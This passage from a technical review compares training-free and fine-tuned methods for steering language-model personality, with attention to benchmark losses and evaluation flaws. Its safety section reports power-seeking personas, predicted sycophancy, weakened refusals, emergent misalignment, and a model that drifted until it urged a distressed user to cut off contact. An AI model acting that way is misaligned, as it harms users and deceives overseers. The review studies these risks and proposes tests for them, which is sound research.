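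The papers disagree more sharply about which part of each block matters. Ye and colleagues argue that personas depend mainly on the MLP, because opposite masks differ more there than in attention. The gap is small. Introversion and extraversion masks differ by 1.44 percent in the MLP and 1.28 percent in attention, and intuition and sensing masks by 0.76 and 0.75 percent. These figures are also based on counts of weights, which don't measure the weights' effects. *Steering at the Source* gives attention the main role and supports this with an intervention.

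Both could be right about their own setting. When a prompt describes the persona, attention has to carry that description to the answer, whereas a mask works without a description. *Tracing the Persona Circuit* suggests that role-play has similarly distinct stages, in which the model gathers clues about the character, combines them into a stable intention, and then turns that intention into words. A mask could act on only the last two stages, in which case restoring the early layers of a masked model should have little effect. The large effect of restoring layer 3 is evidence against this, unless it comes from the general disturbance that the ESFJ control would detect.

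## Side effects on reasoning, fluency and safety

A method can give a model the intended personality and still make it worse at other things. Results differ on how much worse, even for a single method. Deng et al. and Zheng et al. both applied NPTI to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct at a strength of 1.4 and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Deng et al. found that accuracy changed by between +0.3 and −4.1 percentage points, depending on the trait, while Zheng et al. found that it fell by between 5.16 and 66.03 points.

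### The conflict over NPTI

The table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy, in points, for each end of each trait. The last two columns are for DPN-LE at a strength of 0.8.

| | NPTI, Deng and colleagues | NPTI, Zheng and colleagues | DPN-LE | DPN-LE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High openness | −0.8 | −17.59 | −15.62 | −8.49 |
| Low openness | −4.1 | −66.03 | −5.00 | −5.00 |
| High conscientiousness | +0.3 | −5.16 | −5.38 | −6.14 |
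| Low conscientiousness | −1.9 | −29.34 | −1.67 | −1.36 |
| High extraversion | −1.2 | −14.56 | −5.99 | −4.17 |
| Low extraversion | −3.4 | −60.27 | −13.19 | −17.89 |
| High agreeableness | −1.1 | −15.09 | −5.76 | −5.23 |
| Low agreeableness | −3.2 | −33.21 | +1.14 | +0.38 |
| High neuroticism | −2.4 | −27.60 | −18.80 | −11.37 |
| Low neuroticism | −0.5 | −15.09 | −6.97 | −5.76 |
| Average | −1.8 | −28.4 | −7.7 | −6.5 |

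The unsteered model scored 77.9 percent in the first study and 75.36 percent in the second. Meta, which developed the model, reports 79.6. Gaps of this size are ordinary. Lambert cites standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points for repeated runs of the same test, and larger changes when the prompt or sampling settings differ. The two teams therefore started with similar models, and their results differ only once they adjust the neurons.

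Both studies also show the largest losses for low openness, low extraversion and low agreeableness, in that order, and the best result for high conscientiousness. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. A random bug would be unlikely to produce such similar rankings, which look more like one effect that is about fifteen times larger in the second study.

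The prompt is one possible reason. Deng and colleagues used the official Llama settings, and Meta's GSM8K score comes from prompts with eight worked examples. Zheng and colleagues don't state their prompt. Worked examples show a steered model how to set out a solution and where to put the final number. Without them, it might chat about the problem or give the answer in a form the scoring program doesn't recognise. Lambert warns that scores "can plummet" when a test's format doesn't match how a model writes. An unsteered model would handle either prompt, which would explain why the two baselines are so close.

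Other results from the second study fit this explanation. With NPTI set to low openness, the model solved only 9.33 percent of the maths problems, but its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell only from 66.4 to 54.9 percent. If a typical maths problem takes five steps, the unsteered model gets about 94 percent of steps right, and the steered model would have to get only 62 percent right to score so low. That would be a very large drop, given how much smaller the loss on TriviaQA was.

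The TriviaQA baseline gives another reason to check the scoring. Zheng and colleagues report 66.4 for exact matches and 60.60 for F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. By definition, F1 can't be the lower score, because every exact match also earns full marks on F1. The scoring program may accept several versions of an answer for one score and only one version for the other. This mismatch doesn't show that the maths scores are wrong, but it shows that the paper leaves out details of how answers were matched.

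Deng and colleagues' IFEval results are also evidence against the formatting explanation. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, including ones about format. Low openness and low extraversion, the two worst settings for maths, lowered the IFEval score by at most 2.2 points. The largest drop was 5.4 points, for high extraversion. So the models that did worst at maths still followed format instructions fairly well, at least when they were given them.

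The two teams may also have pushed the neurons by different amounts, because the strength of 1.4 multiplies each neuron's 95th percentile, which each team has to estimate from its own data. A short limit on answer length could also matter if it cut off solutions before the final number.

Zheng and colleagues could have narrowed this down by scoring the personality and fluency of their own version of NPTI, but they copied those scores from the first study. Their comparison therefore combines the first study's personality scores with their own maths losses, and there may be no single model that has both. NPTI's effect on reasoning remains uncertain by a factor of fifteen. To settle the conflict, someone would have to run one implementation with both kinds of prompt, count the answers that contain no recognisable number, and read a sample of the wrong answers.

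### What DPN-LE costs

DPN-LE also makes the model worse at maths. The weighted version loses an average of 7.08 points when raising a trait and 5.93 when lowering one. The plain version loses 10.31 and 5.14 respectively. The weighted version's losses are well above its averages when lowering extraversion (17.89 points) and raising neuroticism (11.37).

Zheng and colleagues conclude that DPN-LE preserves general ability much better than NPTI. On maths, that is true if their own figures for NPTI are right, but if the first study's figures are right, NPTI does less damage than DPN-LE. The other two tests don't show a clear advantage for either method. On TriviaQA, averaged over the ten settings, exact-match accuracy falls by 5.8 points with NPTI, 7.2 with DPN-LE and 4.9 with the weighted version. On HotpotQA, where a question requires combining several facts, the losses are 0.5, 1.5 and 1.0,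 but the unsteered model scores only 13 percent, so there is little room for the score to fall.

The ability tests also use a steering strength of 0.8, which gives the plain version a trait score of 8.02. Its main score of 9.11 came from strengths chosen separately for each trait and direction. An unsteered model scores about 6, so the tests measure the side effects of only about 65 percent of the reported change in personality.

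A rough way to compare the methods is to divide the average maths loss by the gain in trait score.

| | Trait score | Gain over 6 | Maths loss | Loss per trait point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPTI, loss from Deng and colleagues | 9.43 | 3.43 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| NPTI, loss from Zheng and colleagues | 9.43 | 3.43 | 28.4 | 8.3 |
| DPN-LE at 0.8 | 8.02 | 2.02 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| DPN-LE, weighted, at 0.8 | 7.84 | 1.84 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

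DPN-LE's losses are less than half of NPTI's by one measurement and about seven times as large by the other. The calculation assumes that losses grow in proportion to the trait score, which probably understates DPN-LE's losses, because fluency falls faster and faster as its strength rises. A fair test would tune both methods to the same trait score and compare their losses.

The plain version's best strength is 0.8 for three of the ten settings (high openness, high extraversion and high neuroticism), so its personality and maths results for those settings come from the same strength. The average maths loss across the three is 13.5 points. The other seven settings use strengths of 1.0 to 1.5, and their maths losses at those strengths are unpublished.

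Zheng and colleagues suggest that NPTI does more harm when lowering a trait than when raising one because lowering it suppresses the model's normal way of expressing itself. But both versions of their own method, DPN-LE, reduce maths accuracy more when raising traits, so this explanation can't apply to lowering traits in general.

### Fluency

DPN-LE's fluency averages 9.08 out of 10 at the steering strengths used for its main trait scores, compared with 9.86 for NPTI. Its fluency is lowest for openness, at 8.56.

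The NPTI score comes from the earlier study by Deng and colleagues, but a difference between the studies' judges can't explain much of the 0.78 gap between the methods. Both studies also scored two kinds of personality prompt, and their scores differed by about 0.1 at most (9.94 and 9.92 in the earlier study, 9.83 and 9.90 in the later one). The way the teams chose steering strengths probably matters more. Deng and colleagues ruled out strengths that made the text clearly less fluent than prompting did, whereas Zheng and colleagues took the strengths with the highest trait scores.

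At a strength of 0.8, DPN-LE's fluency rises to 9.85, about the same as NPTI's, but with a much weaker personality. Fluency can stay high while reasoning gets worse. At this strength, the weighted version scores 9.97 for fluency on extraversion, but the low-extraversion setting loses 17.89 points on maths. The judge rates how well the model writes about social situations, where arithmetic errors wouldn't appear.

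### How a low baseline hides damage from masks

Ye and colleagues tested their MBTI masks on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. On LLaMA-3-8B, the Sparse mask lowered MMLU from 0.378 to 0.362 and HellaSwag from 0.675 to 0.653. The Wanda mask lowered them less, to 0.369 and 0.668. Ye and colleagues describe the loss as very small, at most 1.6 percent. That matches the Sparse mask's MMLU loss in percentage points, but its HellaSwag loss is 2.2 points.

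A larger problem is that Ye and colleagues' unmodified model scored only 37.8 percent on MMLU. Meta reports 66.6 percent for the same model and 68.4 for the instruction-tuned version, using five worked examples. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. The baseline was therefore only 12.8 points above chance, compared with 41.6 in Meta's test.

Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers, its score is

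$$\text{score}=k+\frac{1-k}{4}$$

The same proportional loss of knowledge lowers a score by fewer points when the baseline is low. A score of 37.8 percent means that the model can answer about 17 percent of the questions without guessing, and a score of 66.6 percent means about 55 percent. If a mask destroyed an eighth of that knowledge, the first score would fall by 1.6 points, as it did with the Sparse mask, and the second would fall by 5.2.

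The actual damage could be even larger. Something in the test must have lowered the baseline score, and Ye and colleagues don't state how many worked examples they used or how they extracted the answers. If the unmasked model had the knowledge to answer many questions but didn't give the answers in the right form, the mask could remove much of that knowledge without changing the score.

For comparison with ordinary pruning, the Hugging Face model page *Meta Llama 3.1 8B wanda 2of4* gives MMLU scores for a slightly newer version of the model after Wanda removed half of its weights.

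| | Before | After | Loss | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, persona mask, Wanda | 37.8 | 36.9 | 0.9 | 7% |
| MMLU, persona mask, Sparse | 37.8 | 36.2 | 1.6 | 13% |
| MMLU, ordinary Wanda at 50% sparsity | 65.1 | 50.0 | 15.1 | 38% |
| HellaSwag, persona mask, Sparse | 67.5 | 65.3 | 2.2 | 5% |

If the persona masks had done the same relative damage as ordinary pruning, MMLU would have fallen by about 5 points even from the low baseline. The reported losses are well below that, so the low baseline can't fully explain them. Most of the MBTI results come from masks at 60 percent sparsity, which should do more harm than 50 percent. But Ye and colleagues don't give the sparsity for this test, and a lower one would do much less harm. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), for example, removing 20 percent of the weights with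 Wanda did no visible harm to a model's reasoning on competition maths problems. An LLM judge's rating of the reasoning rose slightly after pruning, from 2.50 to 2.63 with shorter solutions and from 2.23 to 2.30 with longer ones.

Ye and colleagues explain the small loss by saying that their method targets a fraction of the model and leaves the remaining weights "untouched", but the mask sets those weights to zero. They also write that the masks maintain fluency, but they report no fluency scores. Lambert is concerned that a heavily pruned model may lose fluency, factual recall or reasoning in ways that coarse tests don't show.

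Removing scattered weights doesn't make a model much faster on ordinary graphics processors, which work better with regular patterns such as two zeros in every group of four weights. With that pattern, the model scores 28.7 on MMLU, barely above guessing, according to the same model page. A persona mask limited to this pattern would probably remove too much of the model for it to be useful.

### Playing the trait or damaging the network

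In the study by Deng and colleagues, high neuroticism lowered the model's score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 76.5 to 69.5 percent. No other setting caused a drop of more than 2.5 points. The researchers read the answers and found that the explanations sounded anxious and unsure, which they concluded made the answers worse. With high conscientiousness, the model explained its answers in detail and scored 0.3 to 0.6 points higher on every test, but gains that small could be chance.

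A model steered to be neurotic may score lower for two reasons. It may still have the knowledge but be playing an anxious character who abandons correct answers. Or the steering may have disturbed neurons that the model also needs for general knowledge, in which case the lower score reflects damage unrelated to the role.

The maths results from Zheng and colleagues suggest that much of the loss comes from which neurons are changed and how strongly, rather than from the role itself. Low agreeableness lowers the score by 33.21 points with NPTI but raises it by 1.14 with plain DPN-LE. Low openness lowers it by 66.03 points with NPTI and 5.00 with DPN-LE. Over all ten settings, the rank correlation between the two methods' losses is about −0.2, so a trait's loss with NPTI doesn't help to predict its loss with DPN-LE. However, DPN-LE was running at a modest strength, so some of its roles may have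 been too weak to affect the answers.

Steering toward high neuroticism or low extraversion hurts reasoning substantially with both methods, so these are the traits for which the role itself is most likely to be the cause. Zheng and colleagues instead suggest that these traits share neurons with reasoning, but they don't test this. The reason may be simpler for low extraversion. A reserved character gives shorter answers, and a language model often needs to write out the steps of a calculation to get it right. Comparing solution lengths before and after steering would show whether the solutions get shorter.

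The most useful control would be a prompt that makes the unsteered model equally anxious. If the model's CommonsenseQA score fell from 76.5 to 71.5 (an invented figure) under that prompt, playing the anxious role could account for 5 of NPTI's 7 lost points, leaving 2 that might be damage. Neither study reports ability scores for prompted personalities, although both had the prompts. *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models* uses a suitable design, comparing prompting, fine-tuning and steering for the same Big Five traits and measuring changes within each run on MMLU, on tasks for AI agents and on a test of social bias.

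### Safety

Some of the personas are themselves a safety concern. Ye and colleagues extract power-seeking and wealth-seeking personas, and they count a mask as successful when it makes the model less inclined to give "neutral, balanced responses". That is a reasonable measure for studying whether such personas exist in the model, but in a product the same change would make the model's advice less cautious.

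Ordinary traits can have side effects too. A more agreeable model may be more sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear even when the users are wrong. A less conscientious one may skip checks or warnings. These are predictions from what the traits mean in people, and none of the three main studies tests them. Their ability tests cover maths, factual knowledge, common sense and following instructions, but not whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, whether it stays honest under pressure, or how it behaves in a long conversation.

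A change of personality doesn't have to weaken refusals. In an example from Lambert, researchers fine-tuned a Llama model to be sarcastic, caring, casual, protective or poetic, then asked each version where to buy steroids. Every version refused in its own style. The example covers one question and uses fine-tuning rather than sub-network selection, so it shows only that style and refusal can be separated. However, Wu and colleagues made a model far more resistant to harmful requests by scaling neurons, so a personality change that affects the same neurons could weaken refusals.

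Meta tested the safety of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 before releasing it, and also trained it to refuse fewer harmless requests. Meta never tested the model that results when a mask removes 60 percent of the weights, and that model could give unsafe responses or refuse harmless requests.

Long conversations carry a separate risk. Lambert describes experiments from *The Assistant Axis* in which a model talked with a simulated user in emotional distress. Over many turns, the model's internal state drifted away from its normal assistant character, until it encouraged the user to cut off contact with everyone else. Keeping the state within its usual range prevented this. If persona masks work partly by weakening the assistant character, a masked model might start out closer to this kind of behavior. Single-question tests such as PersonalityBench couldn't reveal this risk.

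Narrow changes can also have broad effects. Earlier work found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) extends this finding to other training data and methods and, as its title indicates, links the behaviour to personas inside the model. Masks and neuron pushes don't involve training, so the result may not carry over, but it is still a good reason to test a power-seeking mask on questions unrelated to power.

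### A short list of regression tests

A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The project described in *persona cartography charting language model personality* offers a good starting point. It checks models trained for particular traits on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and uses LLM judges to rate coherence. For a mask or a neuron push, a basic set would be:

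1. **Maths:** Run GSM8K with and without worked examples. Record the length of the solutions and the number of answers without a recognisable result.
2. **Knowledge:** Run MMLU with five worked examples, and check that the unmodified model scores close to the published figure before testing anything else.
3. **Fluency:** Rate the text of the maths and knowledge answers as well as the personality answers.
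4. **Refusals:** Use harmful requests and also harmless ones that sound risky, since a model can get worse in either direction.
5. **Honesty:** Run TruthfulQA, then have a simulated user insist on a false claim and count how often the model gives in.
6. **Long conversations:** Hold conversations of at least 20 turns, some with a distressed user, and compare the early answers with the late ones.

Tests of reasoning, fluency and safety should use the same steering strength or mask sparsity used to measure the personality scores. They should also cover the unmodified model, the model prompted to adopt the same persona, and a version with either a neutral mask or an equally large change to other neurons.

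## Comparison with prompting, fine-tuning and learned masks

Typing "You are an extravert" into a chat model takes a few seconds and requires no access to the model's weights. Fine-tuning takes hours and needs training data but is a well-tested way to change how a model writes. To be useful in practice, a training-free mask or a set of personality neurons has to work better than the prompt or take less time and data than fine-tuning.

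### Masks against prompts and fine-tuning

Ye and colleagues compared all three approaches on AI Persona, their name for Anthropic's model-written questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 50. "Retrieval" means a prompt with persona examples added from a small collection, and "best mask" is the highest score among the plain and contrastive versions of Wanda and Sparse.

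| | Prompt | Retrieval | Best mask | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking, LLaMA-2-13B | 41.0 | 45.5 | 56.5 | 64.0 |
| Wealth-seeking, LLaMA-2-13B | 44.0 | 50.5 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| Hallucination, LLaMA-2-13B | 58.5 | 64.5 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Power-seeking, LLaMA-3-8B | 45.5 | 52.5 | 60.5 | 69.5 |
| Wealth-seeking, LLaMA-3-8B | 47.5 | 59.0 | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| Hallucination, LLaMA-3-8B | 63.5 | 72.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 |
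| Power-seeking, Qwen2.5-14B | 44.5 | 47.0 | 58.0 | |
| Wealth-seeking, Qwen2.5-14B | 46.0 | 56.5 | 67.5 | |

With the 200 questions per test that the scores imply, the standard error of a score near 50 percent is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{200}}\approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 points. The gap between two such scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so it should be around 10 points before we rule out chance. (A smaller gap would be enough if both methods tend to get the same questions right, but checking that requires the individual answers.)

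The masks' lead over the prompt easily meets this standard, at 13.5 to 37.5 points. Their lead over retrieval meets it in seven of the eight rows. Fine-tuning's lead over the best mask, 1.5 to 9 points, doesn't meet it in any row. But fine-tuning comes first in all six rows that include it, even though the best mask score is the highest of four. Fine-tuning is therefore probably the stronger method, at least for power-seeking. Ye and colleagues write that their sub-networks "consistently outperform strong baselines across all evaluation settings", but their fine-tuning results contradict this.

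The prompt was also a weak baseline. When told to seek power or wealth, all three models chose the intended answer less than half the time. Part of the reason may be that the LLaMA-2-13B in this table is the base model. Its four wealth-seeking mask scores match those that Ye and colleagues list elsewhere for the base version. A base model is not trained to follow instructions, so an instruction is a poor way to steer it. Ye and colleagues also tested masks on the instruction-tuned version, where a prompt should work much better, but they give no prompt score for it.

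One of the paper's examples suggests the prompt could work better than its scores imply. Asked whether profit is a company's most important goal, the prompted model answered that it is "indeed the most important goal for a company", then added a caveat. The model with the contrastive Wanda mask answered that profit should be "one of its primary goals", which expresses the persona more weakly.

Ye and colleagues don't describe how they fine-tuned the model or how much data they used to do it. If they fine-tuned on thousands of examples and made the masks from 128 sentences, it's impressive that the masks came so close to fine-tuning. If they used the same 128 sentences for both, fine-tuning would be the better method for that amount of data.

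### Role-playing questions

RoleAgentBench tests whether a model can pick the line a fictional character would say. The table shows accuracy for LLaMA-2-13B, with the number of questions inferred from the percentages.

| | Questions | Prompt | Retrieval | Wanda mask | Sparse mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 98 | 18.4 | 23.5 | 39.8 | 41.8 |
| Harry Potter | 126 | 42.1 | 45.2 | 48.4 | 50.0 |
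| Sherlock | 38 | 42.1 | 44.7 | 52.6 | 55.3 |
| The Merchant of Venice | 24 | 41.7 | 45.8 | 50.0 | 54.2 |
| The Big Bang Theory | 44 or 34 | 29.5 | 34.1 | 52.9 | 50.0 |

Both masks beat the prompt on every script. On the first four scripts together, the model answered 138 of 286 questions correctly with the Sparse mask and 97 with the prompt, a gap of 14 percentage points with a standard error of about 4. But 23 of the 41 extra correct answers come from *Friends*. Without that script, the gap shrinks to 9.6 points with a standard error of 5.1, which is barely small enough to be due to chance.

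For *The Big Bang Theory*, the prompting and retrieval scores are consistent with a test of 44 questions, but the mask scores are consistent with one of only 34, so the methods seem to have been tested on different sets. Even if the prompted model got all ten extra questions wrong, which would raise its score on the other 34 to 38 percent, the masks would probably still lead, but by only four or five questions.

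A more serious problem is that the prompt scores for LLaMA-3-8B are identical to those for LLaMA-2-13B on all five scripts, to two decimal places. If two equally good models answered independently, the chance of five exact matches would be less than 1 in 100,000. The most likely explanation is that someone copied the row, so the masks' lead over prompting on LLaMA-3-8B can't be trusted until Ye and colleagues correct or explain the scores. Two of the five retrieval scores also match. Ye and colleagues report no fine-tuning results for this benchmark.

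### Personality neurons against a good prompt

Deng and colleagues gave prompting a fairer test, because they used the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3-8B. They tried a simple prompt with one adjective, such as "introverted", and a detailed prompt with a description of the trait written by ChatGPT. For fine-tuning they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to each matrix:

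$$W'=W+BA$$

The matrix $B$ has as many columns as $A$ has rows, and this small number is called the rank. With 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a rank of 8, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original weight matrix.

The table shows PersonalityBench trait scores out of 10. The last row is the average rank from the human judges, where lower is better.

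| | NPTI | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9.64 | 9.72 | 9.68 | 9.87 |
| Conscientiousness | 9.25 | 9.24 | 9.24 | 9.23 |
| Extraversion | 9.86 | 9.50 | 9.46 | 9.86 |
| Neuroticism | 9.92 | 7.18 | 9.54 | 9.42 |
| Openness | 8.50 | 6.31 | 9.21 | 9.66 |
| Average | 9.43 | 8.39 | 9.43 | 9.61 |
| Human rank | 2.27 | 2.79 | 2.32 | 2.37 |

On average, NPTI ties with the detailed prompt and scores slightly below fine-tuning. The gap with fine-tuning comes entirely from openness. On the other four traits, NPTI averages 9.67, fine-tuning 9.60 and the detailed prompt 9.48. NPTI scores half a point higher than fine-tuning on neuroticism, although Deng and colleagues describe fine-tuning as the upper limit of their method. *PERSONA* (2026), a training-free method that uses activation vectors, has since scored 9.60 on the same benchmark.

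The human judges ranked NPTI first on average, 0.05 places ahead of the detailed prompt and 0.10 ahead of fine-tuning. If an answer's rank typically varies by about one place from question to question, the average over 200 questions has a standard error of 0.07, so the top three methods are effectively tied. The judges also seem to have found many answers equally good, since the average ranks of the five methods, including 3.40 for PAS, add up to 13.15, while strict ranks would add up to 15.

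If NPTI performs only as well as a one-paragraph prompt, it is probably not worth using for a developer who only wants an extraverted chatbot. The prompt needs no neuron search and works on models whose weights are not public. NPTI needs some other advantage, and there are a few possible ones.

NPTI's scores are more consistent than those from the detailed prompt, with an average variance of 0.49, the same as for fine-tuning, compared with 0.83. Its strength setting also gives finer control than rewording a description. A prompt takes up space in the conversation, and its influence may fade as the conversation grows, while NPTI adjusts neurons at every token. But Deng and colleagues tested only single questions, so a lasting effect is still only a plausible advantage. NPTI is also useful for research, even if the modified model is never deployed. If changing particular neurons reproduces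 the effect of a prompt, that would be evidence about how the prompt works.

NPTI does better against prompts on some other models. These are average trait scores over the five traits:

| | NPTI | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.47 | 8.55 | 8.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.22 | 7.98 | 7.41 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.15 | 7.91 | 8.86 |

NPTI beats the better prompt by 0.92 points on Qwen, but by 0.24 on Mistral and 0.29 on Gemma. However, Deng and colleagues adjusted the intervention strength for each model and don't mention adjusting the prompts. The detailed description did worse than a single adjective on Qwen and Mistral, which suggests that it suited those models badly. A fair comparison would try several prompts per model on separate questions and keep the best, as the researchers did with the strength.

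### Learning a mask by gradient descent

Kim and colleagues' Persona-Pruner method (ICML 2026) also freezes the model's weights and searches for a mask, but it trains the mask and uses it for a different purpose. The persona description stays in the prompt, and the mask is meant to make the model smaller without ruining performance.

After filtering the questions and having a 70-billion-parameter model rewrite the answers, Kim and colleagues have 20,000 training examples per persona. Each neuron in the MLP then gets a score $z_i$. On every pass, the mask keeps the $k$ neurons with the highest scores and switches off the rest:

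$$m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z_i \text{ is among the top } k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The training error is low when the masked model gives the rewritten answers a high probability. Gradient descent depends on how a small change in $z_i$ affects that error, but a small change usually leaves the top $k$ unchanged, so the true gradient is zero. Kim and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator, which treats $m_i$ as equal to $z_i$ when computing the gradient.

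Suppose four neurons have scores of 0.52, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10, and the mask keeps the two with the highest scores. The gradient indicates that neuron 2 slightly increases the error and that switching on neuron 3 would reduce it. One update lowers neuron 2's score to 0.49 and raises neuron 3's to 0.51. Neuron 3 then replaces neuron 2 in the mask, and the model's weights are unchanged.

Three passes through the examples in batches of 16 give the mask about 3,750 such updates. Persona-Pruner therefore requires training, even though the surviving weights keep their original values. Gradients measure how each neuron affects the persona's answers, which activation statistics don't.

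An LLM judge scored role-play from 0 to 100, and the scores are averaged over ten personas. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B without further training after pruning. RoleBench uses known characters such as James Bond, and Alpaca-P uses invented people such as a 44-year-old financial analyst.

| | RoleBench | Alpaca-P |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model, prompt only | 83.35 | 84.86 |
| Persona-Pruner, 25% of MLP neurons removed | 81.20 | 80.19 |
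| LLM-Pruner, similar size | 48.43 | 70.64 |
| Persona-Pruner, 50% removed | 52.82 | 54.69 |
| LLM-Pruner, similar size | 25.61 | 26.60 |

LLM-Pruner, a general-purpose method that removes whole components, was the strongest of the four such methods Kim and colleagues tried on this model at 25 percent pruning. Persona-Pruner lost 2.15 points on RoleBench, 94 percent less than LLM-Pruner's 34.92. Also fine-tuning the remaining weights on the persona examples raised the RoleBench score to 84.26 at 25 percent pruning, slightly above the whole model's, and to 70.37 at 50 percent.

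Most of this success depends on the rewritten answers. When trained on the original answers to the filtered questions, the mask scored 39.36 on Alpaca-P, compared with 70.64 for LLM-Pruner, so training a mask on the wrong text can do worse than ordinary pruning. Nobody has tried selecting neurons with training-free statistics from the same rewritten answers. If that scored close to 80, training the mask with gradients would be unnecessary.

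Whether training improves on a plain prompt depends on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the whole model with a prompt scored 86.66 on Alpaca-P, higher than Persona-Pruner (81.86) or a LoRA adapter (81.57). On Qwen2.5-3B, the learned mask raised the RoleBench score from 45.51 with the prompt alone to 80.89, while removing a quarter of the neurons. The mask must have supplied some of the character in that case, which fits the remark by Zhou and colleagues that "masking is training".

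Kim and colleagues also offer better evidence than Ye and colleagues that different personas need different neurons. A single mask trained on all ten personas did worse on each persona than that persona's own mask. Personas with similar descriptions also tended to have similar masks, with a correlation of 0.65 over the 45 pairs. They report a correlation of 0.99 between two random seeds as a sign of stability, but this only measures whether the seeds agree on how much each pair of personas' masks overlaps. Two runs could agree on that and still choose different neurons for the same persona, such as the financial analyst. The proper test would compare that persona's masks from the two runs directly.

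### Trait adapters that scale and combine

Fine-tuning a separate model for each personality would be slow and wasteful, since five traits that can each be high or low give 32 combinations. Sun, Baek and Kim avoided this in *Personality Vector* (2025) by fine-tuning a model for one trait and subtracting the original weights from the new ones. They could then merge the resulting weight changes with those for other traits.

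In *Persona Cartography* (2026), Baines and colleagues did something similar with LoRA adapters, one to amplify and one to suppress each of the Big Five traits. To mix a personality, they add the adapters to the model with a multiplier for each:

$$W'=W+\sum_t \alpha_t B_tA_t$$

For example, setting $\alpha$ to 1 for extraversion and 0.5 for openness should give a strongly extraverted and mildly open model. A negative multiplier reverses an adapter's effect. NPTI's strength setting offers the same kind of control, but the adapters use weights trained for the trait.

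The researchers tested six models from three families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each adapter shifted its own trait steadily as the multiplier grew. Combining adapters produced roughly the sum of their separate effects, and scores on general ability tests remained largely stable at moderate multipliers. The researchers evaluated the adapters with multiple-choice tests and an LLM judge they had calibrated against human-validated ratings.

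They also compared an adapter with a system prompt over 15-turn conversations. Both lowered the model's openness at first. With the prompt, openness drifted back towards the model's usual level, while the adapter's effect lasted. This directly supports the idea that a change inside the model can last longer than a prompt's effect, although the comparison covers only one trait on one model.

Adapters have side effects too. Lowering agreeableness made the model comply with harmful requests more often. A control adapter, trained with instructions to leave all five traits alone, made the model apologise for nonexistent mistakes almost as often as the high-agreeableness adapter did, so the training procedure itself evidently changes the model's character.

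An independent project has repeated parts of this work on the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Its website is unsigned, so its results deserve some caution. According to *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)*, ten adapters trained from the original trait descriptions all moved their own trait in the right direction, and eight moved it more than any other trait. The project's main page, *Personality in weight space*, reports weaker results for mixtures. Ten of them missed the additive prediction by about half the predicted effect, so a predicted shift of 2 points might come out as 1 or 3. Traits that reinforce each other combined well, but opposing traits didn't.

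Those mixtures used directions extracted from many adapters for single adjectives, so they don't directly refute the claim about trait adapters. But they make it risky to assume, without testing, that a mixture of five traits will behave as planned.

Trait adapters are currently the strongest alternative to sub-network selection. They offer the same main practical benefits, adjustable strength and combinable traits, and Baines and colleagues have tested them on larger models and longer conversations than anyone has used for personality neurons. NPTI's remaining advantage is that it needs no training. No published test compares NPTI, DPN-LE and these adapters on the same questions at the same trait strength, so we don't know which changes personality most with the least damage.

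### Storage, speed and access

Ye and colleagues describe their masks as lightweight, but a mask needs one bit for every weight it covers. For 7 billion weights that comes to

$$\frac{7\times10^9\text{ bits}}{8}=875\text{ million bytes}\approx 0.9\text{ GB}$$

per persona. A rank-8 LoRA adapter on all the attention and MLP matrices of a typical 7-billion-parameter model has about 20 million numbers. At two bytes each, it takes up 40 MB, about one twenty-second as much. Baines and colleagues used a rank of 64, which would bring the adapter to 320 MB, but they found that the trait was still strong when they cut the rank to 1, or about 5 MB.

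Masks for related personas can take much less space if only their differences are stored. The introvert and extravert masks differ at 1.34 percent of positions, and an efficient code needs about 0.10 bits per mask position to record where. Once the first mask is stored, the second would take roughly 90 MB, which is a tenth of the original size but still more than the rank-8 adapter.

Neuron methods need almost no storage. Zheng and colleagues select an average of 1,424 neurons in LLaMA-3-8B, about 72 in each of the twenty layers they steer. Storing each neuron's position and adjustment takes six bytes, so the list takes about 9 KB. Persona-Pruner's mask covers neurons instead of single weights, so it takes 29 KB for the 3-billion-parameter model. Trained methods can also produce small files. *PsychAdapter* (2024) adds 55,296 parameters, about 110 KB, to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model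 and can take several personality scores as input at once.

| | Set-up for one trait or persona | Example data | Storage | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Writing it | None | About 1 KB | Any chat interface |
| DPN-LE | 2,000 forward passes | 2,000 prompts | 9 KB | Activations |
| NPTI | 1.1 hours | 36,000 questions | 260 KB | Activations |
| Weight mask, 7B model | Minutes | 128 sentences | 875 MB | Weights and activations |
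| Persona-Pruner, 3B model | About 3,750 gradient updates | 20,000 rewritten answers | 29 KB | Weights and gradients |
| LoRA, rank 8, 7B model | 2.6 hours | 36,000 questions | 40 MB | Weights and gradients |

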